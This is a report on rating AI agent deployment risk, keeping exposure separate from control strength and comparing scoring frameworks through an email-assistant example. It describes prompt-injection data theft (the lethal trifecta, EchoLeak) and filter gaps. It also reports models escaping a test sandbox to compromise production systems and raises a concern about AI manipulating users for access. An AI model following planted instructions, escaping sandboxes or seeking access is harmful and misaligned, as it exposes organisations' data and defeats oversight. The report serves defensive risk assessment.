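# Rating exposure and controls separately in AI deployment risk

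## What is being rated, and why exposure and controls are kept apart

An AI deployment risk assessment estimates the harm an AI system could cause in the particular setting where an organisation uses it. That harm depends as much on the setting as on the model. The same language model can answer questions about opening hours on a public web page or run inside an agent, a system that calls software tools and takes actions without a person directing each step. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, argues that a mediocre model with permission to change many things can be more dangerous than a stronger one with access to very little.

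Assessors therefore rate two things about a deployment. Exposure is the damage the system could do, or someone could make it do, with the abilities and permissions it has. Control strength is how well the measures around the system prevent or limit harm.

### The terms

Exposure is a system's attack surface and blast radius together, before the assessor gives any credit for controls. The attack surface is the set of routes by which an attacker can influence the system. The blast radius is the damage the system could do if an attacker took it over or it went wrong. Capability and access determine both. Capability is what a model or system can do, such as write working exploit code or plan a long task. Access is the data, tools, credentials and networks it can reach.

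A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a capability or access the system still has. AI developers often call controls "safeguards" or "mitigations". Control strength is how reliably controls work against the attackers or failures they are meant to stop.

Inherent risk is risk estimated as if a stated set of controls were absent, and residual risk is what remains with the controls in place. Inherent risk is close to exposure, but exposure describes only the system. Estimating risk also requires judging who might attack and how often. Two companies running the same assistant with the same permissions have the same exposure, but the one that criminals target more has the higher inherent risk.

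The words "a stated set" matter because an assessor needs to know which controls to leave out. The glossary in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency, defines inherent risk as the risk without any direct or focused action by management to alter its severity. Taken literally, that removes even passwords and door locks, and it is hard to know what the company would look like without them. An assessor can rate the risk without one named control, such as the email filter. NIST also uses "exposure" differently, to mean the combination of a risk's likelihood and impact, which can already include the effect of controls. Readers who use both vocabularies should check which one a table uses.

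"Access" is similarly ambiguous, because people use it both for what an agent can reach and for who can use a model. This report uses "access" only for the first and "user access" for the second. If a company lets only twelve lawyers use an assistant that can read every company file, user access is narrow but access is very wide. Cutting the number of lawyers to six would do almost nothing about an attacker who reaches the assistant by sending it an email, since that attacker never logs in.

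### An assistant that reads and sends email

The rest of this report uses one example. A company gives its staff an AI office assistant that reads incoming email, including from strangers, reads company files, and can send email to outside addresses. A basic filter checks incoming messages for signs of attack.

The weakness of this design is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Suppose a stranger sends an email containing such instructions, and the assistant opens it to write a summary. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models cannot reliably tell their operator's instructions from instructions inside a document. The assistant may therefore search the company's files and send what it finds to the stranger. Willison's "trifecta" is the combination that makes this theft possible: private data, untrusted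 content and a way to communicate with the outside.

Security writers often use this example. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses a hypothetical "Email-Bot" with the same three properties and calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all large language models. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software security non-profit's list of common flaws, describes a mailbox assistant that only needs to read messages but runs on a plugin that can also send them.

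*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that let an outsider extract company data by sending an email. No employee had to click on anything, and the flaw existed despite an injection filter and further defences behind it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, repaired it and reported no known exploitation against customers. It adds that every component in such a case can look legitimate in isolation.

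The company in the example can leave its assistant alone, or it can make one of two changes.

| Version | What the company changes | Attack surface | Blast radius | Control strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | Nothing | Any stranger's email | Company files can leave the company | Basic filter |
| Better filter | Installs a filter that catches more malicious email | Same | Same | Higher |
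| No outside sending | Takes away every means of sending data out | Same | Smaller: the assistant cannot carry files out | Same basic filter |

The better filter makes a successful attack less likely but does not reduce the damage if one succeeds. How much less likely depends on how many times the attacker tries. If a filter stops 95% of malicious emails, and each email is an independent try, an attacker who sends twenty has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from failures, which raises the chance further. Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web security for roughly this reason.

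To stop the assistant from sending data outside, the company has to remove its "send" button and also any tool that loads images from the web or offers links for someone to click, since these can carry data out too. *Agentic Email*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, reports a working arrangement of this kind, in which an agent has read-only access to email, has no internet connection, and can write draft replies to a plain text file for a person to review. Some exposure remains, because a malicious email can still make the assistant give an employee a false summary, and an employee in a hurry can send a poisoned draft without reading it. The company also gives up automatic replies, which may have been why it bought the assistant.

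### The case for two ratings

When a control fails, the system is left with the risk its exposure creates. If an attacker finds a wording that the better filter misses, that attacker can reach the company files as easily as if there were no filter. The version without outside sending still has no way to send the files to anyone, even if its filter fails completely. Where a company has several controls, the others may catch what one misses, so a failure often removes only part of the protection. But controls can fail together, as they did in *EchoLeak*.

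Controls can also be weaker than expected, or switched off. In July 2026 OpenAI's models left the sandbox of a cybersecurity test and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lorica points out that OpenAI had turned off the safety filters for the exercise and that the network isolation was weaker than assumed. With those controls off or weakened, the possible harm depended mainly on what the models could do and what they could reach.

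When auditors check a company's accounts, they assess inherent risk, the chance of a serious error before considering the company's own checks, and control risk, the chance that those checks miss it. According to ACCA, the accountancy body, an auditor who does not plan to test whether the checks work must set the overall risk equal to the inherent risk. In effect, the auditor assumes that the checks do not exist. Under the same rule, an untested filter on the assistant would earn no credit. That is harsh on a company that bought its filter from a reputable vendor, but it prevents the company from treating the purchase as evidence that the filter works.

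The two ratings also rest on different evidence. An assessor rates the assistant's exposure by listing its tools, its permissions and the files its account can open, most of which can be found in configuration settings. Rating the filter requires attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed. The list of permissions can be complete, but the test covers only the attacks the testers thought of. An assessor who merges the two ratings at the start loses track of how much of the result comes from the list and how much from a sample of possible attacks.

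The two ratings also go out of date for different reasons. Exposure jumps when an employee connects the assistant to a new tool, which can take minutes. Willison worries about this with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI systems, because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and one of them may supply the missing part of the trifecta. Controls can weaken without any change at the company, because a researcher has found a new way past the filter. With separate ratings, the company reviews exposure when someone connects a new tool and retests the filter when someone publishes a new attack.

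Different people are also often responsible for the two ratings. A sales manager wants the assistant to send email, an administrator grants the permission, and a security team or an outside vendor runs the filter. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes a related division of labour, in which senior leaders declare how much risk the enterprise will accept, managers below them turn that into specific limits, and system-level staff choose and implement the controls. This separates those who set limits from those who run controls, which is not quite the same as separating exposure from controls. Still, the security team cannot be accountable for a decision to let the assistant email strangers if it never had the authority to refuse.

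Other fields separated exposure from controls well before AI agents existed, and some now require it. IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019), Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2022) requires auditors to assess inherent risk and control risk separately. The revision followed a review that found auditors inconsistent in which significant risks they identified. In June 2015, US bank regulators released a voluntary cybersecurity assessment tool that began with an institution's inherent risk profile before controls. According to CIS's *FFIEC CAT Sunset*, the tool's designers did not intend it to produce one overall maturity level. The regulators scheduled the tool's removal for August 2025, but the Federal Reserve said this was because newer resources had become available and called the tool's fundamental security controls sound.

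### Two systems with the same score

Merging exposure and controls into one number can hide large differences in both. Suppose an assessor rates exposure from 0 to 10 and multiplies it by the share of attacks that the controls miss. The numbers here are invented, and real scoring formulas are more elaborate. A bot that reads out the canteen menu has an exposure of 1 and no controls, so it scores 1 × 1 = 1. An agent that can move money out of the company's accounts has an exposure of 10 and controls that miss one attack in ten, so it also scores 10 × 0.1 = 1.

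If the controls fail, the payments agent's score rises to 10, while the menu bot's stays at 1 because it has no controls to lose. The agent's score also depends on how accurately the testers measured its controls, whereas the bot's does not. If the testers were slightly optimistic and the controls really miss two attacks in ten, the agent's score doubles.

Even if every estimate is right, the menu bot produces frequent small embarrassments, while the payments agent produces a rare large loss. These may average out to the same figure over many years, but a company that the large loss would bankrupt can't rely on that average. Under the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process*, the handbook that US national bank examiners use, a bank should be able to withstand the financial distress a risk could cause, alone or in combination with others. A score of 1 is not enough to check whether it could.

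Plotting exposure and controls on separate axes distinguishes such systems. *AIRQ Introduction* presents a method for rating AI agents from the security company Adversa AI. The method plots attack surface against controls and measures blast radius separately. It labels an agent with a small attack surface and weak controls a "Humble Provider" and one with a large attack surface and strong controls a "Fortified Leader". Adversa AI calls an agent's placement on the chart "a starting point for a risk conversation, not a verdict".

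### The case for one rating

A manager who receives "exposure high, controls strong" still has to decide whether to switch the assistant on. If the assessors don't combine the two ratings, the manager will, probably in a hurry and with less knowledge of how the controls work. In addition to its chart, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* combines all the measures into a single composite score so that buyers can rank agents precisely.

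A large organisation has a further reason to want a single rating, because it may run hundreds of systems on one security budget and needs an order in which to deal with them. NIST recommends a risk register for this, which lists each risk's likelihood, its impact, one rating calculated from the two, and a response. In its sample register, a ransomware attack on the financial systems has a likelihood of 0.9 and an impact of 0.9, which gives a rating of about 80%, top priority and a $3.7 million plan to reduce the risk. A stolen reception-area PC rates 7.5%, and the company accepts the risk and spends nothing. That list would probably be very hard to sort if each row had two unconnected ratings.

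Looking at exposure alone is also dangerous, because almost any useful agent has a good deal of it. A company that refused every system with high exposure would refuse most of the ones worth having. According to the OCC handbook, risk is not necessarily a reason for concern, and examiners should ask whether the bank manages it effectively.

These are good arguments for combining the ratings when a decision is made, but weaker ones for combining them earlier or discarding the separate ratings afterwards. In 2003, bank examiners were already recording both separate and combined ratings on one form. Under the OCC's *Community Bank Supervision*, the examiner rates the quantity of credit risk as low, moderate or high and the quality of its management as strong, satisfactory or weak, then considers both to reach an aggregate rating. All three ratings stay on the form, and the separate ones help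 identify a remedy when the aggregate is too high. The OCC's remedies for an unwarranted risk include reducing exposures (in the banker's sense of amounts at stake), raising more capital and strengthening risk management. A bank with a large quantity of risk under strong management has little to gain from managing it better, and would do more by reducing the quantity or holding more capital against it.

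## How exposure is rated

Methods for rating the exposure of AI agents derive from a method for rating ordinary software. An assessor lists the ways an attacker could reach a system, weights each one, and adds up the weights. Microsoft did this with Windows in 2003, and the method's developers soon found several weaknesses. Most of those weaknesses remain in the AI versions.

### Counting the ways into Windows

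Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, wanted to know how much safer the next version of Windows was than the one on sale. He counted the features attackers could try, since he could not predict which flaws they would find. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) lists 17 kinds of feature that attackers had used before, such as open network connections and guest accounts. Howard weighted each from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9.

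Howard called this "attackability" and distinguished it from vulnerability. Robbers will always be interested in banks, but that doesn't mean every bank has a flaw that lets them in. The score is useful because an attacker cannot exploit a feature that is switched off, even if it has an undiscovered flaw.

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three more kinds of feature and explained how to calculate the score. A Windows service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so a service with both properties adds 2.1. They also checked the scores against experience. Following Microsoft's security checklist on a Windows NT 4.0 web server lowered its score from 598.3 to 395.4, and machines set up that way escaped the Code Red worm.

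They warned against relying on the total, though. Two systems can have the same total but different kinds of weak points, which need quite different repairs. The sum also ignores how features interact. An open connection counts the same whether or not the service behind it has administrator rights, although a service with those rights is much more useful to an attacker. The scores also only work for comparing similar systems, and they thought using them to compare Windows with Linux would be a big mistake.

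Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, added the attacker's effort to the measure. They divided a program's attack surface into methods (pieces of code that take in or send out data), channels (such as network connections) and data (mostly files). Each item contributes its damage potential divided by the effort of reaching it. For a method, damage potential is the privilege it runs with, and effort is the access rights an attacker needs first. In their comparison of two mail servers, damage potential is 5 for a method with full control of the machine and 3 for one with an ordinary user's rights. Effort is 1 if an attacker can reach the method without logging in and 3 if a login is required. A method with full control that anyone can reach therefore contributes 5/1 = 5, while the same method behind a login contributes 5/3, or about 1.7.

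The mail server Courier had 56 methods of the first kind, 31 of the second, and 142 that ran with a user's rights behind a login, which count 3/3 = 1 each. The paper prints the total as 522, but its own terms add up to about 474. The rival server, Cyrus, scored 383.6. Cyrus was also less exposed through data (66.5 against 72.1) but more exposed through channels (3.25 against 2.25). Manadhata and colleagues kept the three scores separate so that an administrator worried about open channels could choose differently from one worried about stolen privileges.

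They then tested how much their choice of weights affected the results, using two file-transfer servers with almost the same number of entry and exit points, 107 for ProFTPD and 109 for Wu-FTPD. With a gap of 2 between successive privilege levels and 17 between access levels, ProFTPD had the smaller attack surface, at 349.7 against 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, it had the larger one, at 1,785.3 against 1,672.1. For the mail servers, the order hardly ever changed, because Courier had 239 entry and exit points and Cyrus only 147. So a ranking will usually stay the same under different weights if the counts are far apart, but may depend entirely on the weights if they are close. Manadhata and Wing later published the metric in a software engineering journal, in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011).

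The idea of effort applies well to the email assistant. A stranger can reach it with only its address and no login, and the assistant then acts with an employee's rights. In Manadhata and colleagues' terms, that is high damage potential divided by almost no effort. This ratio combines the two parts of exposure, which the AI methods mostly rate separately. Effort belongs to the attack surface, and damage potential is closer to blast radius.

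### What the model can do and what the deployment allows

A language model has many abilities that a particular deployment may never let it use. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities from its available affordances. A summary by their organisation, Apollo Research, defines absolute capabilities as the full set of behaviours the system could exhibit, and available affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its surroundings give it. According to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, affordances determine which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express. For example, a model that writes excellent exploit code can't attack a remote server without a network connection.

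Affordances are close to what this report calls access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes them from capabilities and argues for acting on affordances now, because capabilities have some absolute limit and affordances partly determine how close a system gets to it. A company can't easily change what a purchased model can do, but it can choose which tools to connect.

The distinction also matters when a company replaces the model. If the email assistant gets a stronger model with the same permissions, it may become better at finding valuable documents among thousands of others, and a list of its permissions would not show this. An assessor could easily miss the change because most of the methods below, even those with "capability" in their names, measure access in much more detail than capability.

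### AIRQ's ten attack-surface factors

In June 2026 Adversa AI published ratings of 100 agents under its AI Risk Quadrant, or AIRQ. AIRQ rates agents as vendors ship them, using public evidence, and scores their defences separately. A pipeline of AI systems collects the evidence and calculates the scores, and people review the results it flags.

To rate an agent's attack surface, an assessor scores ten factors from 0 (the agent has no such component) to 4 (trivially exploitable). Published attacks on that exact product then add a penalty. An attack described but not demonstrated on the product adds 0.5, a laboratory demonstration adds 1, and a published vulnerability of moderate severity adds 1.5. A severe vulnerability, a real incident or an attack that needs no click adds 2. A factor's score, including the penalty, cannot exceed 5. The assessor multiplies each factor's score by its weight,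 adds up the results, divides the total by 5 and multiplies by 10. The lowest possible score is 1.

The table applies this to the email assistant, on the assumption that it keeps no memory between sessions, works with no other agents, and has no published attacks against it. The filter does not lower the scores, because they rate only exposure. The scores are illustrative, and another assessor might well choose different ones.

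| Factor | Weight | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 12% | 2 | Only staff can type instructions |
| External data | 14% | 4 | Any stranger can send it an email |
| Memory | 10% | 0 | None |
| Reasoning | 8% | 3 | Hidden instructions can change its goal |
| Planning | 8% | 2 | Plans short tasks |
| Tool execution | 15% | 2 | Searches files and sends email, but runs no code |
| Orchestration | 10% | 2 | Chains a few steps without asking |
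| Other agents | 8% | 0 | None |
| Output | 7% | 4 | Can send text, links and files outside |
| Configuration | 8% | 1 | Fixed by the administrator |

The weighted sum is 2.06, so the score is 2.06 / 5 × 10 = 4.12. If an assessor gave tool execution a 3, the score would rise by 0.3. Adversa AI acknowledges that two raters may reach different base scores and that the weights involve editorial judgement about which factors matter most.

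The penalties are harder to defend. If two agents have a base score of 2 on every factor, the first scores 4 if nobody has published an attack on it, while the second scores 8 if researchers have published severe vulnerabilities for all ten factors. This extreme case shows how far the research record alone can move the score. Popular products attract more researchers, and an obscure one may have the same flaws that nobody has looked for. The penalty table also makes no allowance for flaws the vendor has fixed. Adversa AI recognises the problem and advises readers to treat an agent with a clean record as unexamined rather than safe.

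The penalties are partly justified, because a working public exploit makes an attack easier. But an exploit is evidence about the current threat, and that evidence goes out of date much faster than a list of components. An assessor could avoid this problem by reporting the base score and the evidence side by side, so that buyers could see whether a product scored badly because of its design or because many people had tested it.

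### The lethal trifecta

A score of 4.12 out of 10 seems too low for an assistant that a stranger can use to steal company files. The score is too low because it is a sum, and sums leave out interactions, as Howard and colleagues noticed in 2003. Reading outside email adds the same number of points whether or not the assistant can also send files out, even though the theft fails if it can't.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes how untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate outside combine to allow data theft. Removing any one of the three prevents it. An attacker has no way to instruct an agent that reads only trusted content, for example, but that agent may still be dangerous in other ways if it has access to private data and can communicate outside.

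Adversa AI deals with this by setting a minimum score. An agent's attack surface is scored at least 4.8 if it takes in content from anyone other than its operator, can read private or privileged data, and has any default channel for sending data beyond the operator's control. The minimum applies however good the agent's defences are. The email assistant meets all three conditions, so its score rises from 4.12 to 4.8.

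This is better than the sum alone, but the minimum is oddly placed. AIRQ divides small attack surfaces from large ones at 5, so an agent can have the complete trifecta and still be rated as having a small attack surface. With a weak filter, the email assistant would be a "Humble Provider", which Adversa AI describes as "Lowest risk posture by construction". A score within 0.3 of the line triggers a review, but the reviewer can only attach a note, not change the score.

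The minimum can also keep new evidence from changing the published score. Suppose a researcher demonstrates the theft by publishing an attack like *EchoLeak* on this exact assistant. The external data and output factors each rise from 4 to 5, and the calculated score rises from 4.12 to 4.54. That is still below the minimum of 4.8, so the published score doesn't change.

Adversa AI calls the trifecta "nearly universal" among its 100 agents and places 49 of them below the threshold of 5. If both are right, a large share of those agents must score between 4.8 and 5, and their order within that band can't mean much. Reporting the trifecta as a yes or no next to the score would be more informative than building a minimum into the score.

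### AIRQ's six blast-radius factors

The blast-radius scale has six factors, each scored from 0 to 4. Published attacks do not affect it. The assessor divides the weighted sum of the scores by 4 and multiplies by 10, again with a minimum of 1.

| Factor | Weight | What a 4 means | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 20% | Full control of the machine | 0 |
| Files | 15% | Everything, including system folders | 1 |
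| Network | 20% | Unrestricted, with no protection for internal servers | 3 |
| Credentials | 15% | Cloud credentials, server keys and browser profiles | 0 |
| Autonomous action | 15% | Acts alone, with no approval possible | 3 |
| Deployment | 15% | Can publish software and change infrastructure | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1.2, which gives a blast radius of 3.0, on the border between AIRQ's low and medium bands. That also seems low. Half the weight is on running code, holding credentials and deploying software, none of which the assistant does. The file factor mostly distinguishes degrees of write access, and the closest level for an assistant that only reads files is 1, even if it can read nearly all of them. No factor covers how sensitive the files are, so the assistant would get the same 3.0 at a bakery and at a law firm.

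This is partly because Adversa AI is rating products, and a vendor doesn't know what data its customers will store. Adversa AI advises companies to rate each agent twice, once as shipped and once as configured, and says the two results are often points apart. A company using AIRQ for its own deployments would still need to account for the data it stores.

The ratings also depend on the weights. Suppose a coding agent can run commands and edit files inside one project folder (2 for each), reach a short list of websites (1), and act on its own with some approvals (2), but has no credentials or deployment rights. Its weighted sum is also 1.2, so it ties with the email assistant at 3.0. Moving ten percentage points of weight from code execution to network raises the email assistant to 3.75 and lowers the coding agent to 2.75. Either set of weights is reasonable, though a company that worries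 mainly about leaks would probably prefer the second. Manadhata and colleagues found the same problem with the file-transfer servers.

Adversa AI also reports that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius across its 100 agents. Some of this relationship comes from how Adversa AI built the scales, because the ability to run code contributes to both measures. Tool execution may still be a useful shortcut for assessors.

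If the company removes every means of sending data out, the network and autonomous-action factors fall to 0 and the blast radius drops to the minimum of 1. AIRQ's attack surface score also falls, because AIRQ counts outgoing channels as part of the attack surface. Output drops from 4 to 1, so the sum gives 3.70, and the 4.8 minimum no longer applies. In this report's terms, the attack surface has not changed, because strangers can still send the assistant instructions as easily as before.

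### Multiplying instead of adding

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies its factors. The alliance is a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and it designed CBRA to help companies decide how many controls an AI system needs. The formula is:

System risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can act without human approval, and permission is what it can read, change or pass on. Impact is the greatest plausible harm from one bad event. Together, these ratings place the system in a low, medium or high tier. The tier determines how many of the more than 240 controls in the alliance's catalogue the company should apply, from a basic set for low-risk systems to nearly all the relevant ones for high-risk systems.

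Multiplying the exposure ratings has one advantage over adding them. If an agent has almost no permissions, its autonomy shouldn't add much to the risk, and multiplying keeps that contribution small.

However, the paper's text describes a five-point scale for each factor, while the table beneath it gives only low = 1, medium = 2 and high = 3. The example of a high-risk system, an agent that can change access rights in live systems, has scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3. The paper gives their product as 48, but it is 54. No four scores of 1, 2 or 3 can multiply to 48, but scores on a five-point scale can, so the number may be left over from another version. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), which announced the method, also gives 48.

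The paper describes the tiers by how bad the consequences of a failure would be, but gives no numerical limits for them. A company that has calculated a score must decide for itself which tier the score belongs in, and two companies with the same score could reasonably choose different tiers.

On the three-point scale, the email assistant might get 2 for criticality, since staff could write their own emails if it failed. It might get 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission because it can move data out of the company, and 3 for impact. Multiplying the four scores gives 36 out of a possible 81. If the assistant couldn't send emails outside the company, autonomy could fall to 1 and permission and impact to 2, which would reduce the total to 8.

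That is a drop of more than three quarters from one change. Removing outside sending probably reduces the risk a great deal, but the formula counts it three times. The Cloud Security Alliance defines impact as the harm possible given the permissions and autonomy the company has granted, so impact already includes much of the other two factors.

Criticality causes a different problem, because multiplying lets a low score for one kind of harm reduce the score for another. If the company regards the assistant as a convenience and scores its criticality 1, the total halves from 36 to 18, even though an attacker could still steal the same files. Criticality matters when the danger is that a system stops working, but it has little to do with theft.

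The paper also gives an inbox-sorting agent that drafts replies as an example of low risk, because the user would probably notice a serious mistake. It does say that the agent should be tightly sandboxed, and drafting is safer than sending. But its reason for calling the risk low covers only accidents. A user who checks drafts for mistakes may not notice the agent following a stranger's instructions in the background.

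### Two frameworks called ARC

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the Agentic Risk and Capability framework from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The framework starts from a list of what an agent can do. It defines a capability as an action the system can carry out by itself with the tools it has, which covers both capability and access in this report's terms. Each capability brings a set of known risks, as do the agent's components and design. A company using the framework scores every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and applies controls to those that reach its thresholds on both. It does not calculate a total.

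In one example, a research agent that searches the web starts with 38 risks. The company's thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls. Prompt injection through a malicious website remains because it is rated 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. An agent that builds web apps starts with 48 risks and keeps 25, partly because its company uses a lower threshold for likelihood.

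This gives developers a list of things that could go wrong, which is more useful than a number. But the thresholds can exclude severe risks. With the research agent's thresholds, a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 drops off the list. Khoo and colleagues also treat risks from combinations of capabilities as residual risks, to be considered after choosing controls. Reading files and sending email might each look acceptable alone, so an assessor who follows the steps in order could end up considering the trifecta quite late.

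The other ARC is a classification for companies that build their own agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including data sensitivity, reversibility and the paths by which data can leave. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier. The paper's example of a decision support system averages only 1.42, but it is high risk because it scores 3 for handling regulated data.

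The email assistant would be high risk simply because it can send data outside. This rule prevents an average from hiding one serious problem, which is an advantage over AIRQ's weighted sum, but it loses most of the distinctions between agents. An agent needs a 1 on all twelve dimensions to be low risk, and of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. They also calculate an average to help separate the low and medium tiers, but it never affects the result, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2, and a single 2 already makes the agent medium risk.

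Any one score can therefore decide the tier, so a single scoring mistake can put a system in the wrong one. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, but score them 1 for action authority, the level for systems that only read or advise. Their scale reserves 3 for full authority to execute transactions, and a 3 would make the agents high risk instead of medium. Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring among the framework's main limitations.

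### Access that grows after the rating

These ratings describe a system on the day someone assessed it. Howard and colleagues pointed out that a version of Windows with features switched off could become as exposed as its rival once the owner switched them on. This problem is probably worse for AI agents, because people often don't think of connecting a new tool as a security decision.

Adversa AI says ratings need to be updated at least quarterly to stay accurate, and warns that agents with a small attack surface can gain reach without anyone noticing. The Cloud Security Alliance tells companies to rescore a system when they renew a contract or make a material change. Apollo Research would also audit proposals to change a system's affordances, so that the check happens before the system gets new access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises the more speculative concern that advanced future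 systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access.

An assessor can rate the access that staff can add without asking anyone. This avoids a full audit of every small connection, which would be slow and which employees might start working around. Suppose the company removes outside sending from the email assistant, but any employee can connect it to a messaging app in two clicks. The assessor would rate it as if the app were already connected, which restores the trifecta. To get the lower score, the company would have to require an administrator's approval for new connections.

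## How the strength of controls is rated

An administrator's approval for new connections is a control, and an assessor has to decide how much credit to give it. The assessor can easily check that the approval screen exists. Checking that every kind of connection goes through it takes more work, and finding out whether an attacker or an impatient employee can get around it takes even more. Many ratings are based on little more than the control's existence, although readers will probably take a high score to mean that the control works.

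### Existence, coverage and resistance

An invoice and a settings page are enough to show that the email assistant has a filter, but the filter's coverage depends on whether everything the assistant reads passes through it. A filter that scans the text of incoming emails may not scan attachments, calendar invitations or files that a supplier put in a shared folder. Office assistants are among the best-defended agents Adversa AI rated, but it found that even the strongest of them filter what the user types and not the documents they retrieve. A product can therefore have a good filter and still follow instructions hidden in a file.

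A company's controls also cannot cover systems it does not run. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe failures between different organisations' agents that fall outside any single organisation's controls. If the email assistant starts arranging deliveries with a supplier's agent, the company can filter the messages it receives, but it cannot control who else can instruct the supplier's agent.

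Resistance is whether the control still works against an attacker who studies it and changes approach. It depends on the attacker as well as the control. A filter that is strong against a mass-mailed scam could be weak against someone who has bought a copy to practise on. FAIR, a method for estimating risk in money, also defines control strength relative to what attackers can do.

### AIRQ's five defence factors

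An assessor rates an agent's defences under AIRQ by scoring five factors from 0 to 3 and adding them up, for a total between 0 and 15. This keeps more detail than the single mitigation factor in AIVSS, OWASP's system for scoring AI vulnerabilities. The scores below are illustrative and assume that the email assistant runs in an ordinary cloud container, sends email without human approval and keeps basic logs.

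| Factor | What a 1 means | What a 3 means | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrails | A basic filter for obvious attacks | Several layers of checks, with trusted instructions kept separate | 1 |
| Execution isolation | A container with a known escape or no network limits | An operating-system sandbox with restricted files and network | 1 |
| Action controls | Approvals that are partial or easy to bypass | Detailed, mandatory permissions that deny by default | 0 |
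| Output guardrails | Basic checks on content or format | Several layers of checks, with a record of where content came from | 0 |
| Monitoring | Logs without active monitoring | Full audit trail, anomaly detection, automated response and certification | 1 |

The assistant scores 3, and AIRQ treats 7 as adequate. If the company installs the better filter, and the vendor has published technical documentation and test results for it, the input score rises to 2 and the total to 4. The total would be 4 whether the filter stopped 95% or 60% of malicious emails, because the levels are based on the type of filter. Failures limit the score on two of the five scales. A sandbox with a demonstrated escape gets only a 1, as does an approval system that is easy to bypass. But no level on any of the five scales requires a particular attack success rate.

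Adding the factors also lets monitoring make up for weak prevention. An agent with a 3 for monitoring and a 1 for everything else reaches 7, so AIRQ would place it among the well-defended agents even though its filters are basic and its approvals easy to bypass. The automated response that a 3 requires could limit some of the damage, but it would not help much if a single email were enough to cause that damage.

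AIRQ rates agents as vendors ship them, so a sandbox that customers must switch on earns credit only when a company rates its own configuration.

AIRQ caps the score for action controls at 1, however detailed the permissions are, if a user can switch off the approval system in one step, for example with a command or an "always allow" button. The same cap applies if users can permanently exempt a type of action, because those exemptions accumulate until few actions still need approval. This is one of the better rules in AIRQ because it rates the control as busy people will use it.

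The cap is the same no matter who can use the switch, though. Approval is close to optional if any employee can use it, but most of the protection remains if only two administrators can. Adversa AI itself advises companies to ban auto-approve modes by central policy, and a company that has done so could reasonably rate its own approvals above 1.

### Caps for weak evidence

AIRQ also limits each defence score by the quality of the evidence behind it. A control can score 3 only if outsiders can verify it, through published security research, open code or, as supporting evidence, a compliance certificate. Technical documentation from the vendor allows a score of up to 2. If the assessor has to infer the control from the product's design, the maximum is 1. A control with no evidence scores 0.

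Because of these caps, a score reflects both how strong a control is and how much outsiders can verify about it. Suppose two agents run in identical sandboxes, but one vendor publishes its code and the other publishes only a description. The first agent can score 3 and the second 2, although the sandboxes are equally hard for an attacker to escape. A buyer who sees the 2 can't tell whether the sandbox is mediocre or whether nobody outside the company has examined it.

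Adversa AI accepts that its caps penalise strong controls in closed products. It argues that the caps put the burden of proof on vendors and reward those who let others inspect their work. It also says that its input and output scores are often inferred or based on vendors' claims, so it prefers to err on the low side. The caps resemble the auditor's rule that an untested control earns no credit, but they are milder because a documented control still gets two points out of three.

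AIRQ is inconsistent about the highest score a control can receive on the basis of vendor documentation. Its table of caps allows a 2, but according to its discussion of limitations, closed-source agents with strong but unverifiable controls cannot score above 1. Across the five factors, a cap of 1 would limit a fully closed agent to a total of 5, below AIRQ's threshold of 7 for adequate controls, while a cap of 2 would let it reach 10. The raters seem to have used the higher cap, since 44 of the 100 agents scored 7 or more even though little of their credit rested on public evidence.

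A company can avoid confusing a control's strength with the evidence for it by recording both in its ratings, such as "sandbox: strong, according to the vendor" or "sandbox: moderate, tested by us in May". A manager then knows whether to ask for a better sandbox or a better test.

### What the ratings of 100 agents found

No public evidence supported 83% of the defence credits that Adversa AI gave. Many of those controls may work well, but a buyer has only the vendor's word or the assessor's inference that they do.

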